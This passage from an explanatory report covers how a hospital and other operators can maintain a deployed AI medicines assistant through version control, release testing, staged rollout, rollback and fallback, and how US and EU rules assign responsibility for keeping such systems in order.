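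A lock file doesn't fix flaws already in the locked versions, so someone must update it regularly. In an AI system, whether to lock a version or update it automatically also depends on the component. The hospital tested its assistant with a particular model, so it should keep that version until it has tested another. The hospital wants the newest edition of a guideline as soon as the publisher releases it, so the index should update automatically.

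### Testing a new model

An operator can check a new model by comparing it with the old one. Before the provider retires the old model, the hospital can put the same questions to both and have a pharmacist examine the answers that differ. After the retirement date, the hospital can compare the new model's answers only with those it saved from the old one.

An average score can hide new errors, and running each question only once is also unreliable. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites tests on open models in which a single run missed 42% of the questions on which the models' results had reliably changed. The measured change also depends on the scoring rule. In one model change the paper measured, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 percentage points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 under a more forgiving rule. A hospital whose filter reads the dose from a fixed place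 in the answer would need the strict rule.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio repairs prompts that fail after a switch to a new model. Staff run a set of test tasks, rewrite the prompts for those that fail, and repeat until all pass. They then run their ordinary regression tests and add any further failures to the set.

### A test taken from the release note

When tools or libraries change, operators have to repair ordinary code, and they increasingly ask AI models to write the repairs. An adapter, a layer of code between the model and the tool, can confine the repair to one place, but someone must then update the adapter, as Rodrigues and Vas (2026) point out in *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications*. Either way, the operator has to decide whether the repair is good enough to release.

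*Accepted but Wrong*, from November 2026, measured how often a release check accepts a wrong repair. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They wrote 73 tasks based on 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript) and the database SQLite. One change made Python's addition of decimal numbers more accurate, so new totals no longer matched those stored in a company's ledger.

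Each task had a program that worked on the old version and a finite set of code fragments for repairing it, so the researchers could run every possible repair. They judged each repair on hidden inputs, then determined whether it would have passed a release check on a few visible inputs. The expected results came from running the old program on the old version.

A check on typical inputs released 41.0% of the wrong repairs. The researchers then added one "edge input", chosen from the release note to exercise the documented change, and the share fell to 6.5%. The check blocked 1.0% of correct repairs both times. In a later stage, the researchers added wrong repairs that matched the old results on typical inputs:

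| Inputs in the check | Wrong repairs released, first menu | Wrong repairs released, harder menu |
|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% | 33.7% |
| Plus one edge input from the release note | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Plus up to three inputs written by GPT-5.6-luna | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Plus only those inputs for which GPT-5.6-luna said the old result still applied | 15.7% | 13.5% |

GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, received the release note and the requirement but not the program or the hidden inputs. The inputs it generated worked about as well as the researchers' own. Using the model to select which old results still applied made the check worse, because it tended to discard the inputs that revealed the change.

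The exact percentages depend on which wrong repairs are included. Of those built to look right on typical inputs, 16.8% still passed with the edge input. Using the edge input and GPT-5.6-luna's inputs together would have been safer, since only 10 of 297 such repairs passed both. The researchers wrote the tasks, the edge inputs and the hidden inputs, which may have made the edge inputs unusually effective.

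Results were weaker when models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a menu. The first two columns of figures give the share of wrong programs released, among those that ran without an error. The last gives wrong programs released as a share of all attempts:

| Model | Typical inputs | With the edge input | Share of all attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% | 12.0%; 2.9% |
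| qwen3.6-35b | 65.3% | 11.3% | 22.6%; 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% | 8.2%; 5.8% |

GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model tested, made fewer mistakes, but the edge input missed almost half of them. That estimate comes from only 23 wrong programs, so the true share could be quite different, but it still suggests that this check will catch a smaller proportion of errors as models improve.

The models' own tests were a poor substitute. The tests that gpt-oss-20b wrote for its programs rejected 61 of its 94 correct programs because the model had predicted the wrong results.

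A test with a typical input can miss a fault, as the renamed kidney field in the hospital's dose calculator shows. The faulty calculator gives every patient the dose for healthy kidneys, so a test patient with healthy kidneys gets the right answer before and after the change. Staff who read the release note would know to test a patient with poor kidney function, but some suppliers change their tools without issuing one. This method also assumes that the old result is still correct. After a guideline revision it may not be, and a pharmacist then has to supply the new answer.

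### Waiting periods and staged release

An operator that waits before installing a new version gives others time to find some of its faults. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing an ordinary update, though it proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Tanaka and colleagues found that early users of the feature most often set the wait to seven days.

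Most known attacks are short. William Woodruff, an advocate of waiting periods, examined ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). Waiting does little against malicious code that stays inactive for longer than the waiting period, as GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that delaying updates relies on other people installing the bad version first. The LiteLLM attack partly supports this, since 13 user reports helped PyPI to act. But security researchers also scan new packages without waiting for victims, and a delay gives them time to do so.

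Waiting cannot reveal faults that affect only the hospital's own prompts and documents. To find those, the hospital can first run the new version on real questions while doctors still see only the old version's answers. It can then give the new version a small share of the traffic. Suppose the assistant gives 2,000 answers a day, the new version handles 5% of them, and 1 in 200 of the new version's answers is dangerously wrong. The hospital would need about 600 answers from the new version, or six days, for a 95% chance of at least one such error, and someone would still have to notice it.

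Each conversation should stay on one version. Otherwise a tool call written for one version may run on another, as in the GitHub case that Kim and Kang reproduced.

### Faults caused by patching

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes several outages that followed maintenance work in November 2026. Microsoft's email and Copilot assistant failed on 11 November. The company cited a failed server upgrade and a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. A waiting period of a few days would not have exposed a fault that took months to appear.

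On 17 November a classified network at the US National Security Agency went offline during what the agency called routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said urgent patches to the programming language PHP had left some systems unable to restart. Apple blamed an internal update for its disruption that day. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure.

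AI has increased the amount of patching by making flaws easier to find. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells security testing, told Reuters, which supplied the article, that emergency patches often reach central systems within hours and without full testing. The causes of the recent tech outages were still unclear. Hurried patching could plausibly explain some of them but has been confirmed as the cause of few.

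Delaying a patch is also risky, because attackers can study it to learn which flaw it fixes. An operator can reduce the conflict between speed and testing by rushing only the most urgent fixes. Of about 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, 1,363 were known to have been exploited. The hospital could install the fixes for those the same day, after a short test, and put most others through the normal process. The true number exploited may be higher, though, and a flaw in a part that anyone can reach over the internet may need to be fixed just as quickly.

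Maintenance can add a noticeable number of faults. If the hospital installs 50 updates a year and 1 in 50 introduces a fault, the updates will introduce an average of one fault a year. A release test that catches 80% of these faults would reduce that to one every five years.

### Rollback, fallback and retirement

Rollback means returning to the previous version. The hospital should save the model's version, prompt, index and settings as a set, because it tested them together. An old embedding model, for example, cannot search an index built with a newer model. Staff should also decide beforehand which result will trigger a rollback and who may order it.

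Rolling back an update is not always safe or possible. The older version may contain a security flaw that the update fixed, and the provider may have retired the old model. Rolling back also cannot undo actions an agent has already taken, such as deleting a record.

The hospital therefore needs a fallback that works without the model. The assistant could stop giving doses, clearly say that it has stopped, and show the current guideline with the duty pharmacist's number. The fallback can also fail unnoticed, so someone should test it every month by switching to it and dialing the number. A second provider's model could also serve as the fallback, but only if the hospital has tested its prompts on that model and keeps those tests up to date.

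Eventually the hospital will retire the whole assistant, perhaps because nobody has time to look after it. Staff should then switch it off and also cancel its access keys. PyPI warns that attackers can use a stolen long-lived key long after the theft.

### What servicing costs

There is little evidence on how much time and effort updates take, and most of it comes from companies describing their own work. Tursio took a couple of months to change models the first time, and a couple of weeks for later changes, when it followed a set procedure. These are calendar times, so they don't show how many people were involved, and the later changes might have been easier even without the procedure.

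Staff time is likely to cost more than computing. *Accepted but Wrong* used one call to a cheap model per task to write the extra test inputs. If a pharmacist needs three minutes to check an answer, checking a sample of 50 takes two and a half hours a week, which adds up to 130 hours a year.

### A schedule for the medicines assistant

This schedule assumes moderate fault rates, such as one filter fault a year, and the hospital should adjust it as it learns its own.

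| Part and owner | Version rule | Regular check | Events that start extra work | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (software team) | Fixed, with its retirement date in the inventory | 200 dosing questions a week; 50 real answers checked by a pharmacist | Retirement notice, alarm | Previous model and prompt, if still available |
| System prompt (software team) | Fixed, with dated copies | Read it through every three months | New model or hospital policy | Previous prompt |
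| Index of guidelines (pharmacist) | Automatic daily refresh | Weekly questions on recent revisions | New guideline, drug recall | Link to the publisher's guideline |
| Stored answers (software team) | Delete after 24 hours | Weekly check that deletion works | Any change to the model, index or calculator | Switch storage off |
| Dose calculator (pharmacist) | Fixed, if the supplier allows it | Weekly test patients, some with poor kidney function | Release note, alarm | Pharmacist calculates the dose |
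| Output filter (pharmacist) | Fixed threshold and dose list | Weekly safe and excessive doses; full review every six months | New drug, guideline or model | Stop giving doses |
| Software packages (software team) | Lock file, with a seven-day wait | Monthly updates | Urgent security fix | Previous lock file, if it has no urgent flaw |
| Fallback (duty manager) | Written procedure | Monthly drill | Change of staff or telephone number | Switch the assistant off and tell every ward |

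If the hospital uses AI agents to maintain its code, a registry check such as YUL can stop them from adding outdated packages between the monthly updates.

One event often requires work on several rows. When a new guideline raises the maximum dose of the blood thinner, the pharmacist has to replace the document, have the stored answers deleted, change the filter's limit and correct the expected answers in the weekly test. If the pharmacist replaces only the document, the assistant may find the right dose, but the filter will block it.

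## Who is obliged to keep a deployed AI system in order?

The hospital can name an owner for every row of its maintenance schedule, but those owners all work for the hospital. They cannot make the provider announce a change to the model or make the calculator's supplier keep an old version running. Laws and regulators' guidance close part of this gap, but as of late 2026 the binding rules mostly concern changes that a product's maker intends to make. The broader duties are voluntary, exclude language models or have not yet started to apply.

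### The division of responsibility

Suppose the provider updates the hospital's rented model, and the new version sometimes leaves kidney function out of its calls to the dose calculator. The provider's tests still pass because they do not include the hospital's prompt or calculator. The hospital's weekly test might catch the fault, but nobody at the hospital knows to run it on the day of the update. If a patient bleeds after a wrong dose, the family will complain to the hospital.

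A contract could require the provider to give notice, but a small hospital that rents a model on standard terms has little power to negotiate. The parties can also understand a contract differently, as happened with the upgrade to the chatbot Tessa.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to make a new submission to the agency. This suits a scanner better than a model that its maker wants to retrain every year, so the FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance on these plans for AI, a plan should have three parts:

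1. a description of the planned changes
2. the methods for developing, validating and releasing them
3. an assessment of their impact

For example, the maker of a sepsis model could plan to retrain it each year on recent patients and release the new version only if its calibration met a set standard. The FDA would review this plan once, along with the device, so the maker would not need a new submission for each retraining. Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

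Such a plan does not cover changes the maker did not foresee, such as the new laboratory test kit that shifted the inputs to Clalit's model. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, identifies the same weakness in the FDA's quality rules. The rules require new checks after release when the design changes, but a generative AI system's performance can drift even if its design stays the same.

The FDA has proposed broader monitoring. Its January 2025 draft, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, recommends that manufacturers generally have a plan for monitoring performance after a product goes on sale. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the agency has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but lacks a central way to track how they perform in use, a gap that a new contract should help to close.

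Hospitals have a narrower duty under US law. They must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a medical device, but not malfunctions that hurt nobody, so they don't have to tell a regulator about a latent fault until it has injured someone.

These rules also have little bearing on language models so far. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The hospital's medicines assistant might not even count as a device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA considers, among other things, whether software supports a professional's judgement instead of replacing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. An assistant that shows doctors the guideline behind each answer is therefore more likely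 to fall outside the rules, even if that guideline is out of date.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI that addresses the faults described in earlier sections much more directly. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, the FDA recognises that a device can change through its prompts, retrieval, guardrails or a third party's model, and asks how device makers should detect changes to a model supplied by another company. The possible controls it raises range from a record in the maker's own files to FDA authorisation before a change takes effect.

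Under one idea in the paper, a model's provider could choose to send the FDA confidential information about the model, which device makers could then refer to in their own submissions. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting this information would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to show that their products were safe.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice, and that the monitoring might require new legal powers. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. It is not guidance, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not propose policy changes.

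### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act calls the maker of a finished AI system its "provider", even if the maker rents the model inside it, and calls the organisation that uses the system its "deployer". A hospital that builds its own medicines assistant is usually both.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess people's credit. Under Article 72, the maker must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the maker and the authorities and stop using the system. If a hospital's system failed a test, the logs would also help the hospital find the earlier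 answers it needs to review.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A daily refresh of the guideline index would not count if the maker had planned for it. A provider's unannounced replacement of the model might count if it made the system less accurate.

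It is less clear who would then be responsible. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the maker's duties. Read literally, this could include a company that changes a rented model without notice, but the Act does not address that case directly. The Act requires the maker and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. A hospital or device company could use that agreement to ask for notice of changes.

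None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of them were due to begin, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
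| Part of a product under EU safety law | Medical device | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly meant to allow time to prepare technical standards and guidelines, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. Suppliers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation up to date for companies that build on their models, but the Act does not clearly require them to give notice before each change.

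High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will also be exempt until their design changes significantly, except for those intended for public authorities, which have their own deadline. The exemption avoids suddenly imposing new rules on old products, but it also gives makers a reason not to change old designs.

### Bank supervision in the United States

Banks have had guidance on looking after their models for longer than most industries. US supervisors used SR 11-7 from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

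The new guidance describes many of the practices in the hospital's schedule. It recommends an inventory of models, checks before first use and continued monitoring as customers, data and markets change. A bank that rents a model may never see the supplier's code or data, but the guidance still recommends that the bank monitor whether the model remains accurate and fit for its purpose.

However, the guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore doesn't cover a bank's chatbot, although the agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for whatever it leaves out. The guidance is also voluntary, so supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion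 in assets.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and helped write the guidance, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents. Such a request does not create new rules (The Financial Express, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*).

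On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of generative AI and agents. The OCC calls these "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework creates no enforceable requirements. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists practices that a bank may adopt, such as reviewing a system after a material change, watching for rare but harmful events, and testing how it would suspend a system and recover. Checks can also take account of a bank's reliance on models that other companies continuously update.

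State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions for examiners in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Some state attorneys general want Congress to go further than the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

### Three faults under four sets of rules

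The rules differ most in how they would treat faults that nobody intended:

| Rules | Stale index | Silent change by the model's provider | Broken guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Only if the maker planned updates to the index | Only if the plan anticipated such a change | Covers planned changes to the guardrail, not an unnoticed failure |
| AI Act, once the high-risk duties begin | Probably, since retrieved guidelines appear to be input data | Possibly a substantial modification, if someone detects it | Yes, through monitoring, if the monitoring tests the guardrail |
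| 2026 bank guidance | Not for language models | Not for language models; recommends monitoring other rented models | Not for a filter that only applies fixed rules, which does not count as a model |
| OCC framework for examiners | Monitoring may reveal it, but is voluntary | Checks may allow for it, but are voluntary | Testing may reveal it, but is voluntary |

A change control plan applies when the maker decides to change something, so it is a poor fit for a stale index, where the fault is that nobody changed anything. Duties to monitor performance cover more kinds of decay because they do not depend on knowing the cause. They still depend on good tests. A hospital could faithfully monitor its assistant's average accuracy without ever testing its filter with an excessive dose. Neither the AI Act nor the bank guidance sets a fixed interval between tests.

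### How many hospitals check their models

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

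Hospitals were more likely to run local checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built their own models. Hospitals that buy their models and have little spare money may therefore be the least likely to notice decay.

The figures come from hospitals' own reports and concern predictive models, so they may not reflect how hospitals treat chatbots in 2026. A hospital that has evaluated a model also may not be checking it regularly, which matters because Kopanitsa's study shows that calibration can worsen within months.

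### Notice of changes and guaranteed lifetimes

Regulators could require providers to announce changes and keep each version running for a minimum time. The best argument for notice is that providers already know when they have made a change, while customers must spend money to infer it from test questions or token probabilities. Notice would also make existing tests more useful, because staff could run them straight after each change.

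Guaranteed lifetimes would give operators time to test a replacement. A hospital that must have a pharmacist review the new model's answers could easily need more than the two weeks' notice that Google gave for Gemini 4 Argon.

Supporting models for a long time is expensive, however. A provider that released a model every two months and supported each for two years would have to run 12 versions at once and fix security problems in all of them. It would probably pass the cost on to customers, including those who would rather have the newest model.

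Advance notice can also delay urgent fixes. If a provider discovers a jailbreak that defeats its safety filter, waiting 30 days to fix it would leave customers exposed, and the announcement might help attackers find the weakness. An exception could let the provider fix the filter at once and notify customers afterwards. Customers couldn't test the change first, but they would still know when to start looking for problems.

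Deciding which changes should require notice is harder. A rule limited to new model weights would have missed the traffic change that worsened Anthropic's routing error in August 2025. A rule that covered every adjustment to a provider's servers would send operators more notices than they could use. Providers also cannot give advance notice of bugs they have not found, so for those a duty to report problems promptly once discovered would help more.

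Duties on operators raise a different objection, which is that small operators may be unable to meet them. A large hospital can spare a pharmacist to check answers every week more easily than a rural clinic can. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that requirements should rise in proportion to a device's risk, without abrupt steps between categories. Under that approach, a clinic could skip elaborate checks on a tool that books appointments but would still have to check doses, since a wrong dose is just as dangerous there as in a large hospital.

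Sharing the work could reduce the burden. The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of independent organisations maintaining test data and carrying out some evaluations. A group of clinics could share one set of dosing questions and pay one pharmacist to keep the answers current, but each clinic would still have to test its own index, prompt and filter.
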